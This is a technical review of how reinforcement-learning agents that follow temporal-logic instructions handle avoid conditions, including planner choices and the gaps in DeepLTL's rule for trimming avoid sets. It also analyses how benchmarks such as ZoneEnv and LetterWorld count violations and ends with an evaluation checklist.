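A violation rate of 2 per cent over three steps is about 0.7 per cent per step. The rate barely changes as colours are added, and most of the extra failures are episodes that ran out of time. All the other methods in the comparison would need retraining for this test, because their networks have no input for a colour like teal.

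The flat violation rate is expected from the reduction, because every step forbids two colours whether the arena holds four or ten. The policy cannot see the neutral colours, so its inputs look much the same in either case. The test confirms that an avoid clause still constrains the agent when it names an unfamiliar colour, but it provides no evidence about larger avoid sets, which would fill more of the arena with forbidden zones.

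### A forbidden zone in the way

In their ablation, Guo and colleagues used one zone per colour and placed the forbidden zone between the robot and its goal, so that no robot could succeed just because its route happened to be clear. For ¬magenta U blue, for example, the robot has to go around magenta to reach blue. They compared the full GenZ-LTL, a version that receives the plain bit encoding instead of the merged readings, and DeepLTL.

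The version without the reduction was safer than DeepLTL, and the full method was safer still. Guo and colleagues credit the constraint with the first improvement and the reduction with the second. They plot the rates but don't give the numbers, so the exact contribution of each is unknown.

There is good evidence that the reduction helps, since the two versions of GenZ-LTL differ only in their inputs. The evidence for the constraint is weaker because DeepLTL differs from the reduced version in its encoder, curriculum and penalty, and it trains on shorter episodes. Any of these differences could affect how often it crosses the forbidden zone. Looking ahead is not a factor, because each task has only one step.

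GenZ-LTL still needs to be compared with an agent that has the same inputs and episodes but a fixed penalty of 1 in place of the multiplier. If that agent did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from giving the policy "reach" and "avoid" directly as inputs. The experiment would now be quick to run, since Jackermeier and colleagues train ten GenZ-LTL policies in 3.7 minutes in Jaxolotl, compared with 13.4 hours for the original code.

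### What the training does not guarantee

Yu and colleagues prove that their algorithm for this kind of constraint converges to a locally optimal policy if the world has finitely many states and actions, some policy satisfies the constraint from every feasible start, and the safety value, policy and multiplier are learned at suitably separated speeds. These conditions are far from those of ZoneEnv. Yu and colleagues call them strict and ideal, and simplify the algorithm for their larger experiments. On a small control problem with a known solution, their learned feasible set matched the true one. They also warn that the method is meant to be safe only after training. It causes more violations early in training because the agent explores the edge of the feasible set.

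GenZ-LTL departs further from the proof in its policy update, which replaces the condition on every state with a condition on the average over the states the agent visits. Many safe states can therefore offset a dangerous one, unless the multiplier network gives the dangerous one a larger multiplier. This is hardest for rare states because the network has few examples of them to learn from.

Recorded trajectories can also bias the V_h network. If time runs out while a robot is heading for blue, the record contains no violation, and the network learns that the robot's position was safe. Chen and colleagues point out the same source of bias in their work on humanoid robots. To address slow and unstable estimates, they take the largest h over a random number of future steps, then use the network's own estimate for the remaining steps only some of the time. On simulated and real robots, this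 identified unsafe states more accurately than one-step updates did. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learns a separate estimate of how likely a state is to be infeasible, which would avoid reading a probability from the sign of V_h. No agent that follows LTL instructions uses either method yet.

The robot can also run into trouble between subgoals, even with better estimates of V_h, because the safety value covers only the current avoid set. Suppose the robot must first reach green, then reach yellow while avoiding blue, and a blue zone lies just behind the green one. While the robot is heading for green, blue is neutral, so the reduction removes it from the lidar readings. The robot can enter green at full speed, and at that moment the program switches to the next subgoal and blue appears directly ahead. If the robot is too close to stop, it starts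 the new subgoal in an infeasible state. Training includes abrupt switches like this, which may teach the robot some general caution on arrival, but it cannot slow down for a particular zone it does not yet observe.

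## Choosing which sequence to follow and which avoid conditions to keep

During an episode, the planner decides which sequence or subgoal the policy receives. In DeepLTL, it also decides which assignments stay in the avoid set. A bad decision can send even a careful robot along a dangerous route or remove a forbidden zone from its instructions.

DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL run almost the same loop:

1. The program reads the current assignment and updates the automaton's state.
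2. If the state has changed, the program lists the candidates, which are whole sequences in DeepLTL and single subgoals in GenZ-LTL.
3. It scores each candidate from the agent's current position and selects the one with the highest score.
4. The policy pursues that candidate until the automaton changes state again.

The program does not reconsider its choice while the automaton stays in the same state, even if the route turns out worse than expected from its score. GenZ-LTL makes an exception only for subgoals that take too long.

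### What the scores measure

DeepLTL scores a sequence σ by its value V(s, σ). Under DeepLTL's training rewards, this value is the discounted probability of success minus the discounted probability of a violation. Jackermeier and Abate point out that V is therefore a lower bound on the discounted probability of success. The score covers every step of the sequence, so an avoid set that applies only at a later step can already lower the score.

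GenZ-LTL scores a subgoal by V_r(s, σ) − λ(s, σ)V_h(s, σ), the same combination of reward and safety that it uses in training. The score accounts for the current avoid set but not later ones.

A small example shows how much weight each score gives to avoidance. Suppose the robot may go to either green or yellow but must avoid blue on the way, and the program scores the two options separately. Green is 100 steps away, but with probability p the robot touches blue at step 50. Yellow is 150 steps away, with no risk of touching blue. In the table, the GenZ-LTL score uses the average value of V_h, 2p − 1, and includes only the reward for this subgoal.

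| Score, with γ = 0.998 | The program picks green if p is below |
|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL's path weights | any value |
| GenZ-LTL with λ = 0 | 9.5% |
| DeepLTL | 4.5% |
| GenZ-LTL with λ = 1 for both options | 2.8% |

GCRL-LTL always picks green because its weights don't account for the ban on blue. GenZ-LTL gives some weight to avoidance even when λ is 0, since a violation ends the episode before the robot can collect its reward.

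In practice, λ differs between subgoals, which can distort the comparison. V_h is negative for a fairly safe subgoal, so −λV_h is positive and a larger λ raises the score. Suppose green has V_r = 0.80, V_h = −0.90 and λ = 0.5, so its score is 1.25. Yellow has V_r = 0.85, V_h = −1 and λ = 0.1, so its score is 0.95. The program picks green, although yellow is better on both reward and safety. Training lowers λ wherever V_h is negative, so the distortion should shrink as training continues.

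### A forbidden zone in front of the nearest goal

Jackermeier and Abate designed a ZoneEnv layout to test whether a method considers avoidance when choosing where to go. The instruction is (¬blue U (green ∨ yellow)) ∧ F magenta, and a blue zone makes green riskier to reach than yellow. They ran 100 episodes for each of five trained policies.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 9.2% |
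| LTL2Action | 50.2% |
| DeepLTL | 79.6% |

GCRL-LTL's planner chose green, and its run-time rule then rarely managed to steer the robot around blue. GCRL-LTL succeeded in 85 to 89 per cent of episodes on the six ordinary ZoneEnv tasks in the same paper, so this weakness mostly doesn't show up in random layouts. LTL2Action has no planner, but its policy receives the whole formula, including the ban on blue.

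Jackermeier and Abate credit DeepLTL's result to its choice of sequence, but their definitions suggest that it comes from the policy's choice of colour. After the robot reaches either green or yellow, the remaining task is F magenta, so both colours lead to the same automaton state and belong to the same reach set. V(s, σ) therefore can't be used to choose between them. The planner can only choose whether the robot should visit magenta before or after one of them. The policy receives "reach green or yellow, avoid blue" and picks the colour.

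GenZ-LTL's search supports this reading. Guo and colleagues describe it as DeepLTL's search with an extra step that splits the members of each reach set into separate subgoals. GenZ-LTL's planner would therefore choose between green and yellow, using a score that includes the danger of entering blue.

In either design, the component that chooses the destination must account for the avoid set. If GCRL-LTL's planner picks green, the worker never receives yellow as a goal. Even a worker that avoided blue perfectly could only look for a way around it, and the robot would be stuck if blue completely surrounded green.

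DeepLTL's planner does make this kind of choice when the options lead to different remaining tasks. For example, an instruction might allow the robot to visit green and then magenta, or yellow and then green, while avoiding blue throughout. The two options are separate paths through the automaton, and the avoid sets affect the value of each.

### Removing assignments from the avoid set

To avoid ruling out harmless deviations, DeepLTL trims each avoid set at run time to what Jackermeier and Abate call strict negative assignments. Suppose the agent is at step i of a path, and an assignment would move the automaton to some other state q′. The program keeps the assignment in the avoid set only if

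V(s, rest of the chosen sequence) − max V(s, σ′) ≥ 0.4,

where the maximum is over all sequences σ′ that lead from q′ to acceptance. In other words, the assignment stays if it would lower the estimated value by at least 0.4. A lower threshold makes the agent follow its path more closely, and a higher one gives it more freedom to deviate.

In the blocked-route instruction, the path that visits green or yellow first has magenta in its first avoid set. But visiting magenta completes part of the task, so the value should rise, and the program removes magenta from the set.

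The rule also helps with the formula ¬b U (a ∧ (¬d U c)), for which the direct path forbids both b and d after a. Suppose a LetterWorld agent has just found a and is four moves from c. With γ = 0.94, the chosen sequence is worth 0.94⁴, or about 0.78, if the agent always succeeds. The two deviations compare as follows:

- **Letter b:** the agent still needs only c, so the value stays at about 0.78 and the program removes b.
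- **Letter d:** the agent has to find a again before c. If this takes eight moves in total, the value is about 0.61. The loss of 0.17 is below the threshold, so the program removes d too.

The agent can now take a direct route to c even if it crosses b or d, which the formula allows. If it does cross b, the automaton changes state and d becomes a violation, so the program has to compute a new avoid set.

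The rule compares both values from the agent's current position, not from the place where the deviation would happen. If d lies far from a and c, the estimate doesn't account for how far the agent must go to get back.

### A gap in the rule for real violations

The formula for strict negative assignments does not cover dead ends. After a violation, no sequence leads to acceptance, so there are no values to take a maximum over. Jackermeier and Abate do not specify what the program should use instead, and the choice determines whether an avoid clause still applies early in a long task.

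If the program counts a dead end as 0, the difference equals the value of the chosen sequence, so a violation stays in the avoid set only while that value is at least 0.4. For a policy that always succeeds after k steps, the value is γᵏ, which falls below 0.4 at about 458 steps in ZoneEnv and 15 moves in LetterWorld. When completion is further away than that, the program would drop the violation from the avoid set and so allow the policy to enter a zone the formula forbids.

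On the six finite ZoneEnv tasks in the paper, DeepLTL's successful episodes took between 106 and 303 steps on average, so the problem would seldom arise there. It would matter more for tasks that continue forever, such as repeatedly visiting blue, green and yellow without ever entering magenta. On that task, DeepLTL completed an average of 1.71 rounds per episode, or roughly one every 585 steps if the episodes ran for the full 1,000 steps. Even if the program scored only the first round, the value at the start would be about 0.31, and magenta would drop out of the avoid set.

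In a similar LetterWorld task, the agent must keep visiting four letters and never touch two others. DeepLTL averaged 3.05 rounds in 75 moves, or about 25 moves per round. The value of one round is then about 0.22, so the avoid conditions for both forbidden letters would be dropped.

A dangerous route would make the problem worse, because the risk of a violation lowers V. Suppose the policy succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes and commits a violation halfway through the rest. V is then below 0.4 whenever the task has more than about 322 steps left, instead of 458. The program would therefore lift the ban for shorter tasks on a route where the robot is more likely to break it.

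How long the forbidden zone stays out of the avoid set depends on how often the program applies the rule. If the program applies it at every time step, the zone returns to the set once the robot is close enough to completing the sequence. If the program applies it only when selecting a sequence, the zone stays out of the set until the automaton next changes state.

Two simple changes would avoid the problem. The program could count a dead end as −1, the reward for a violation in training, which would keep the violation in the avoid set whenever V was at least −0.6. More reliably, it could search the automaton for dead ends and never remove the assignments that lead to them. GenZ-LTL and StructLTL derive their avoid sets from the automaton's structure alone, so the distance to the goal doesn't affect whether a violation stays in the set.

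### The dispute over looking ahead

Jackermeier and Abate argue that an agent needs to consider later goals to find a good route. Their example is F (blue ∧ F green), an instruction to visit blue and then green. A myopic agent goes to the nearest blue zone, even if another is much closer to green. If the nearest blue zone is 50 steps from the agent and 200 steps from green, the trip takes 250 steps. Going through a blue zone 80 steps from the agent and 60 steps from green would take 140.

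Looking ahead can matter for avoidance too. Suppose the robot may visit either green or yellow, then has to reach magenta while avoiding blue. If blue lies between green and magenta, yellow may be the better first stop even if it is further away. DeepLTL's policy and score both depend on the later avoid set. GenZ-LTL scores only the trip to green or yellow, so it may pick green even though blue then blocks the way to magenta.

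The measured step counts are only limited evidence that looking ahead makes an agent faster. On one ZoneEnv task, F (green ∧ (¬blue U yellow)) ∧ F magenta, DeepLTL took 303 steps on average and the myopic GCRL-LTL took 452. But RAD-embeddings took 470, even though its policy receives an encoding of the whole automaton, so the methods evidently differ in speed for other reasons too.

A comparison by Guo and colleagues supports this. On four of DeepLTL's ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL's successful episodes took 14 to 16 per cent more steps than DeepLTL's. The gap was as large on one task where the robot can succeed by going straight to yellow, with no later goal to consider, so most of the difference probably comes from how the robots move. GenZ-LTL was slightly faster on three of the four corresponding LetterWorld tasks and slightly slower on the other.

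These tasks use random layouts, where choosing without looking ahead may seldom hurt performance. StructLTL's tests in the altered ZoneEnv showed that looking ahead clearly helps when one step can make a later one impossible.

Guo and colleagues accept that looking ahead could save steps, but argue that its drawbacks outweigh this benefit. Their first objection is that the number of possible sequences grows too quickly for training to cover them, so an instruction may produce a sequence unlike any in training. GenZ-LTL's 32 ZoneEnv subgoals could form 1,024 ordered pairs and 32,768 triples, before applying any rules about which subgoals can follow each other. LetterWorld's 24,576 subgoals could form about 604 million pairs. Limiting the policy to the next few steps also limits the benefit of looking ahead.

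DeepLTL doesn't need to train on every sequence if its network can generalise, as it did on LetterWorld tasks twice as long as its training sequences.

The other objection is that an agent may not see its later goals. If magenta is out of range, knowing that it comes next does not help the robot decide which green zone to visit first. Guo and colleagues tested this by training both methods in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv with only half of the environment visible. The test tasks included three nested LetterWorld instructions and tasks with two reach-avoid steps. GenZ-LTL had a higher success rate and a lower violation rate.

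In this test, DeepLTL's access to later steps did not give it an overall advantage when visibility was poor. But poor visibility may not be the cause of its lower success rate, because GenZ-LTL also outperforms DeepLTL when the whole environment is visible. If the objection is right, looking ahead should become less useful as less of the environment is visible. Researchers could test this by training two policies that differ only in whether they receive the full sequence or just the current subgoal, then comparing the performance gap at several levels of visibility.

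### Options that depend on later subgoals

A middle course is for the agent to pursue one subgoal at a time but account for later subgoals in how it reaches the current one. *Generalization of Temporal Logic Tasks via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) does this with options, which are reusable policies for reaching particular subgoals. Each option receives its own subgoal and the list of subgoals that follow.

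In one of their examples, the agent starts in a room with a key. A second room has a red ball, and a locked door separates it from a third room with a blue ball. If the task is "red, then blue", an ordinary option for reaching red ignores the key, so the agent later has to go back for it. An option that also receives "blue" can learn to pick up the key first.

At run time, the program lists the sequences of subgoals that would complete the task. The task "a, then b or c, then d or e" has four such sequences. A learned value function scores each sequence, and the agent runs only the first option from the highest-scoring sequence. When that option finishes, the program removes the completed part of the task and chooses again. Xu and Fekri also use the value function during training to pass information about later rewards back to earlier options.

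The sequences contain only subgoals to reach, so this method plans ahead for goals but not for forbidden zones. After each update to the task, the program finds every proposition that would make the remaining formula false. While an option runs, the program uses a Q function to identify and ignore actions that lead too close to any of these propositions. Like GCRL-LTL's rule, this protects the agent only after the planner has chosen a route. Jackermeier and Abate criticise the method for this reason, and a layout with blue in front of green could mislead its planner too.

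The list of unsafe propositions is more exact than DeepLTL's original avoid set, however, because it contains violations but not deviations.

### Giving up on a subgoal

A planner may also choose a subgoal that the agent can never complete. Guo and colleagues give the example ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), which tells the robot to avoid yellow until it reaches either magenta or a place that is both blue and green. If the blue and green zones do not overlap, only magenta is possible, but the planner has no map to show this in advance.

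GenZ-LTL handles such cases with a time limit for each subgoal:

(1 + ε) × μ,

where μ is the largest number of steps that the trained policy needed to complete a subgoal at the end of training, and ε adds a margin. For example, if μ is 300 and ε is 0.2, the robot has 360 steps. If the automaton has not changed state by then, the program marks the subgoal as impossible from that state and selects the best remaining one. It stops with a failure when none are left.

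The program makes an exception for accepting states, because the robot may be succeeding when the automaton stays in one. For example, a robot that has to stay in green forever may keep the automaton in the same accepting state.

The avoid clause applies throughout these attempts. GenZ-LTL pairs every subgoal available from an automaton state with the same avoid set, so the robot avoids yellow both while looking for an overlap of blue and green and after switching to magenta. A failed attempt wastes time but does not violate the instruction, provided the policy keeps the robot out of the avoid set.

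To test the time limit, Guo and colleagues generated layouts in which blue and green did not overlap and were both closer to the robot than magenta. The value functions usually ranked blue ∧ green above magenta, even though the correct V_r for an impossible subgoal is 0. GenZ-LTL's robot could switch to magenta when the time ran out, while robots using the other methods often got stuck.

The result supports having a time limit more than it supports GenZ-LTL's training, since none of the other methods had a time limit. DeepLTL would need to split its reach set, as GenZ-LTL does, in addition to having a time limit. Blue ∧ green and magenta both complete the task, so DeepLTL puts them in the same reach set, and its planner has no other sequence to switch to.

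The time limit is especially useful under GenZ-LTL's strict constraint, because an agent waiting in front of a forbidden zone can try another subgoal before the episode ends. But the program cannot distinguish an impossible subgoal from one that is slow to reach. In a 1,000-step episode, two failed attempts of 360 steps each would leave only 280 steps for the rest of the task.

Switching also cannot undo an earlier choice that made the rest of the task impossible. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GenZ-LTL can run out of subgoals even when the instruction was satisfiable at the start. They suggest trying the possible subgoal sequences one by one from the beginning, which requires being able to reset the agent in the same environment.

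## How benchmarks count avoidance violations

For tasks that an agent can finish, Jackermeier and Abate report only the share of episodes that satisfy the formula and the average number of steps in those episodes. If the success rate is 90 per cent, the violation rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. In ZoneEnv, the failures also include wall contacts.

Guo and colleagues report three rates for each task:

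- success rate = episodes that satisfy the formula ÷ all episodes
- violation rate = episodes that violate the formula ÷ all episodes
- other rate = 1 − (success rate + violation rate)

Their rerun of DeepLTL shows why the split matters. In ZoneEnv, on ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green), the robot succeeded in 88 per cent of episodes and violated the formula in 9 per cent, so most failures were violations. In LetterWorld, on ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))), the agent violated the formula in 1 per cent of episodes, but it succeeded in 81 per cent, so its result would look worse if only success rates were reported.

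The other rate covers every kind of non-completion, not just running out of time. When Guo and colleagues replaced the point robot with a four-legged one, an episode also ended if the robot fell headfirst. Jackermeier and colleagues point out that an agent can make its task impossible without violating the formula, for instance by entering a room that locks behind it. Some continuation would still logically satisfy the formula, even though the agent can't carry it out, so the episode counts as non-completion.

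An agent can also get a low violation rate by doing nothing. With the four-legged robot, DeepLTL's violation rate and success rate were both zero on three of the longer tasks.

### Formulas that a finite episode can violate

If b comes before c, the episode permanently violates ¬b U c. But F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) only requires one visit to a from which the agent reaches c without touching b. If the agent touches b after its first visit to a, it can return to a and try again as often as it needs to. The avoid clause still matters because the agent must return to a after each breach, but this leads to extra steps or non-completion and never counts as a violation.

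G has the opposite effect. SpecRLBench, by Guo and colleagues, includes a LetterWorld task that requires, among other things, G(a → (¬d U e)). Each time the agent visits a, it must then reach e before d, and reaching d first even once permanently violates the formula.

An avoid clause inside F can also have no effect. One of the ZoneEnv tasks in the GenZ-LTL paper contains F(¬green U yellow). When the robot enters yellow, ¬green U yellow is true regardless of what happened earlier. The whole expression is therefore equivalent to F yellow, and the robot can cross any amount of green on the way. A LetterWorld task in the same paper contains F(¬(f ∨ g ∨ h) U a), which is equivalent to F a.

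The GenZ-LTL paper has 16 finite tasks, and a finite episode can violate nine of them. For each of these nine, the table gives an event that would violate it.

| Task | Violating event |
|---|---|
| F d ∧ (¬f U (d ∧ F b)) | f before d |
| ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))) | a before b |
| ¬(j ∨ b ∨ d) U (a ∧ (¬c U (f ∧ F(g ∧ (¬d U e))))) | j, b or d before a |
| ¬(f ∨ g) U (a ∧ (¬b U c) ∧ F(d ∧ (¬e U f))) | f or g before a |
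| F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) | blue before green |
| ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green) | magenta or yellow before blue |
| ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) | green at any time before the task is complete |
| ((green ∨ blue) → (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow | green or blue, then yellow before magenta |
| ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F(green ∧ (¬blue U magenta))))) | magenta or yellow before blue |

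Six of the other seven tasks contain only requirements that start with F. The seventh is ((a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) → F(e ∧ F(f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i), which forbids nothing. If the agent visits a, it must also visit e, f and g in that order, but it can always do so later.

Even in the table's nine tasks, only some of the avoid clauses turn a single mistake into a violation. The last task has three avoid clauses, and only the first does this. The ban on blue before magenta is inside an F, so breaking it is never a violation. The ban on green applies after the robot reaches blue, but entering green then is only a deviation, as in the nested-until example, because the robot can return to blue and start again.

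### How the other tasks dilute the averages

Guo and colleagues average the violation rate over groups of four tasks. A task that no finite episode can violate should contribute a zero to the average. The table separates these tasks from those that a finite episode can violate, using DeepLTL's violation rates from the same paper.

| Group of four tasks | Tasks that can be violated | Average over all four | Average over those that can be violated |
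|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, taken from the DeepLTL paper | 2 | 0.5% | 1% |
| LetterWorld, new | 2 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| ZoneEnv, taken from the DeepLTL paper | 4 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| ZoneEnv, new | 1 | 3% | 12% |

Guo and colleagues designed the new tasks to have longer sequences and stricter safety requirements, and measured strictness by how many propositions appear under a negation. This count is a poor measure because three of the four new ZoneEnv tasks cannot be violated. DeepLTL's average violation rate was lower on the four new ZoneEnv tasks than on the old ones, but its rate on the only new task that can be violated was 12 per cent, higher than on any of the old ones.

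Averaging dilutes the violation rate even more for the four-legged robot. DeepLTL's rate was 39 per cent on that one task and zero on the other new tasks, so its average was 10 per cent.

### Violations on tasks that cannot be violated

GCRL-LTL has a nonzero violation rate on six of the seven tasks that no finite episode can violate. The rates are 2, 7 and 15 per cent in LetterWorld and 8, 9 and 11 per cent in ZoneEnv. LTL2Action also has rates of 1 or 2 per cent on the three ZoneEnv tasks. Under the paper's definition of a violation, all of these rates should be zero, and Guo and colleagues do not explain why they are not.

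Wall contact might explain the ZoneEnv figures if the evaluation program counts it as a violation, but it cannot explain the LetterWorld figures, because LetterWorld's grid wraps around and has no walls.

GCRL-LTL's nonzero rates more likely arose because the program counted breaches of the planned avoid conditions. If the program stops the episode when the agent breaks the condition on the current leg of its chosen path, it records a deviation from that path as a violation. This fits the pattern across tasks, since all six tasks with nonzero rates contain a "¬… U" clause, and the seventh, where GCRL-LTL's rate is zero, contains no negation. The evidence is only circumstantial, because a translator can attach avoid conditions to an automaton even when the formula has no negation.

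If the explanation is right, GCRL-LTL's violation rates on the other nine tasks may also be too high and its success rates too low, because some of the stopped episodes could have recovered. Its violation rate would then measure something different from the violation rates of other methods.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by applying one automaton to every method. SpecRLBench makes this easy because its environments return the set of true propositions at every time step. An evaluator can record these sets, run the formula's automaton over them, and count a violation only when the automaton enters a state from which it can never accept. The same record could be used to count separately how often each agent violated its own planned avoid set.

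### Endless tasks

No finite episode can satisfy a task such as G F blue ∧ G F yellow ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬magenta, so it has no meaningful success rate. Jackermeier and Abate count completed rounds instead and report no violation rate, although three of their six recurring tasks include a permanent ban. Once the agent breaks the ban, the automaton can no longer visit an accepting state, so the count stops rising. DeepLTL's average of 1.71 rounds on this task could therefore come from a slow robot that avoided magenta or from a fast one that often entered it early.

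Guo and colleagues report two figures for each endless task, using episodes of 750 moves in LetterWorld and 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv, ten times as long as those in training. The first is the share of episodes that violate the G ¬α clause. The second is the average number of visits to accepting states or, for a task that requires the robot to stay in yellow forever, how long it had been there without leaving when the episode ended.

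The violation rate counts only breaches of the clause that applies throughout the episode. In GF(e ∧ (¬a U f)) ∧ G ¬(c ∨ d), that clause is G ¬(c ∨ d), so touching c or d is a violation, while touching a between e and f only makes the agent lose a round. The average number of visits also leaves out episodes with a violation. If a reckless agent breaks the ban in most layouts, its average covers only the layouts where it happened not to.

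Longer episodes give an agent more chances to break a permanent ban, so these rates are not comparable with rates from ordinary episodes. On the task that bans magenta, DeepLTL broke the ban in 38 per cent of episodes. If the risk were the same in every step, this would be about 4.7 per cent over 1,000 steps, because 1 − 0.62^(1/10) ≈ 0.047.

### Sampled and deterministic actions

Jackermeier and Abate test DeepLTL with sampled actions in LetterWorld and FlatWorld, but usually not in ZoneEnv. Guo and colleagues use deterministic actions in both of their environments, so the agent always takes the policy's most likely action instead of drawing one at random.

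On the four LetterWorld tasks that appear in both papers, DeepLTL succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of episodes with sampled actions and in 81 to 91 per cent with deterministic ones. The two groups trained their policies separately, so the choice of actions may not explain the whole gap. But Guo and colleagues also ran both modes in LetterWorld and found that sampling raised both DeepLTL's success rate and its violation rate. GenZ-LTL performed consistently in both modes.

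Loops probably explain much of the difference in success. LetterWorld has no randomness once an episode has started. If a deterministic agent returns to a square while pursuing the same sequence, it receives the same inputs, so it repeats the same moves until the 75 moves run out. An agent that samples its actions will eventually make a different move and leave the loop.

Guo and colleagues argue that sampling is unsuitable for evaluation, since an agent can complete a reach-only task by wandering about, and a random action can cause a violation that the mean action would not. However, deterministic tests can miss violations that occur when actions are sampled. Suppose an agent passes a forbidden letter five times per episode and has a 1 per cent probability of sampling the forbidden move each time. With deterministic actions it never violates the formula, while with sampled actions it does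 so in about 4.9 per cent of episodes. During training, PPO also optimises the agent's performance under sampled actions. The relevant violation rate depends on whether the agent will run with deterministic or sampled actions, and a benchmark can easily report both rates.

### Layouts without an obstacle

Random layouts often let an agent obey an avoid clause by luck. In LetterWorld, an agent given the instruction ¬a U b might ignore the ban on a and walk to the nearest b by a shortest route. With two copies of b in random positions, that walk takes 2.7 moves on average and crosses 1.7 squares before reaching b. The two copies of a are somewhere among the 46 other squares, so by a rough calculation the agent would step on one in only about 7 per cent of episodes and succeed in the other 93 per cent without any ability to avoid a.

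With five forbidden letters instead of one, the same agent would violate the instruction in about 32 per cent of episodes. A violation rate of 5 per cent would therefore be good with five forbidden letters but almost no achievement with one. No published table for these methods includes an agent that ignores its avoid sets, although running this baseline would take little compute.

Evaluators can also make the forbidden zones harder to avoid. Besides the test in which a forbidden zone always blocks the way, Guo and colleagues varied the size of the ZoneEnv zones from 0.2 to 0.6 (the default is 0.4) and the number of zones per colour from one to five. They added zones only for the colours to avoid, because extra goal zones would have made the task easier. Every method performed worse as the zones took up more of the arena.

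In SpecRLBench's variants with moving zones, a forbidden zone could drift over a stationary robot, so doing nothing no longer guarantees a zero violation rate. Some violations may also be unavoidable, so a fair comparison would give every agent the same layouts and zone movements.

### Time limits and step counts

The usual limits of 75 moves and 1,000 steps also affect the violation rate. An agent that runs out of time during the first stage never faces the later avoid clauses, so a slow agent can have a low violation rate on a long task. Guo and colleagues doubled the limit when they tested longer chains of subgoals, which gives slow agents more time both to succeed and to violate an avoid clause.

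Both groups average the number of steps over successful episodes only, which can make a careless agent look efficient. Suppose the direct route takes 100 steps in every layout, but a forbidden zone blocks it in 30 of 100 layouts, and the detour takes 200 steps. A robot that takes the detour whenever the direct route is blocked succeeds every time and averages 130 steps. A robot that always drives straight ahead succeeds in 70 layouts and averages 100 steps, because the average excludes its 30 violations. Guo and colleagues treat the number of steps as a secondary measure because it matters less when the success rate is low. A fairer comparison would include only the layouts in which both robots succeeded.

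### Small samples and long tasks

For most tasks, Guo and colleagues train five policies and run each for 100 episodes. Even if none of these 500 episodes contains a violation, the true violation rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 − p)^500. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.6 per cent, so that is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

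The published figures are also rounded to two decimals, so a reported rate of 0.00 could mean one or two violations in 500 episodes. With two violations, the upper limit rises to about 1.3 per cent.

The 500 episodes are not fully independent, since each policy contributes 100 of them and may have a weakness that affects many at once. On the endless task with the ban on magenta, DeepLTL's violation rate averaged 38 per cent with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, which suggests large differences between trained policies. For predicting how a newly trained policy will behave, the sample size is therefore closer to five than to 500. Even if all five policies were good, up to 45 per cent of training runs could plausibly produce a bad one, because at that rate there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of getting five good policies in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

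Small risks also add up over a long instruction. If each subgoal has an independent 2 per cent risk of a violation, the risk over ten subgoals is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Keeping the total at 1 per cent would require a risk of about 0.1 per cent per subgoal. An agent with no violations in 500 single-subgoal episodes could still have a risk of 0.6 per cent per subgoal, and therefore nearly 6 per cent over ten. The longest reach-avoid chains that Guo and colleagues tested have five subgoals.

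### A checklist for testing avoidance

1. Choose formulas that a finite episode can violate. A search of the automaton for reachable states from which it can never accept will identify them.
2. Put the forbidden zone on the direct route in at least some layouts, and run an agent that ignores its avoid sets as a baseline.
3. Save the assignment at every time step and count violations with the same automaton for every method. Count deviations and wall contacts separately.
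4. Publish success, violation and non-completion rates for each task, not only averages over a group.
5. State whether the agent samples its actions, and test the mode in which it will run.
6. Compare step counts on layouts where every agent succeeded.
7. Decide in advance how small a risk the test should rule out, run enough episodes to do so, and show the results for each trained policy.
8. Test instructions as long as those the agent will receive, and give the violation rate per subgoal as well as per episode.

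## What the measured violation rates show

No published comparison meets every item on this checklist, and most report only success rates. Nearly all published violation figures come from Guo and colleagues, who developed GenZ-LTL and whose comparisons favour it. The DeepLTL group's results allow a partial check of those figures.

### Success rates in the DeepLTL paper

Jackermeier and Abate trained five policies per method for 15 million steps and ran each for 500 episodes per task. On five LetterWorld tasks, DeepLTL succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes on average, GCRL-LTL in 94 and LTL2Action in 62. On six ZoneEnv tasks, the same methods averaged 93, 87 and 62 per cent. RAD-embeddings also averaged 93 per cent on those six tasks, so DeepLTL was faster there but not more reliable.

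The gap was widest in FlatWorld, where DeepLTL averaged 97 per cent on five tasks and the two older methods averaged just under 60. GCRL-LTL scored zero on one of these tasks, F (orange ∧ (¬red U magenta)). No finite episode can violate this formula, so GCRL-LTL probably failed by being too cautious. Another test task requires red and magenta to be true together, so the two regions overlap. An agent close to magenta is therefore also close to red, and GCRL-LTL's rule would keep turning it back.

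### Failures by kind

Guo and colleagues reran all four earlier methods alongside GenZ-LTL, with 15 million training steps per policy, 500 test episodes per task and deterministic actions. The table averages their results over the nine tasks that a finite episode can violate. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Method | LetterWorld, 4 tasks: success / violation / non-completion (%) | ZoneEnv, 5 tasks: success / violation / non-completion (%) |
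|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 48 / 27 / 26 | 47 / 23 / 30 |
| GCRL-LTL | 71 / 8 / 21 | 84 / 5–6 / 10 |
| RAD-embeddings | 81 / 11 / 8 | 87 / 4 / 9 |
| DeepLTL | 80 / 2 / 19 | 89 / 6 / 5 |
| GenZ-LTL | 96 / 0 / 4 | 98 / 1 / 1 |

GCRL-LTL's violation rates may be too high, because the program seems to have counted breaches of its planned avoid conditions as violations.

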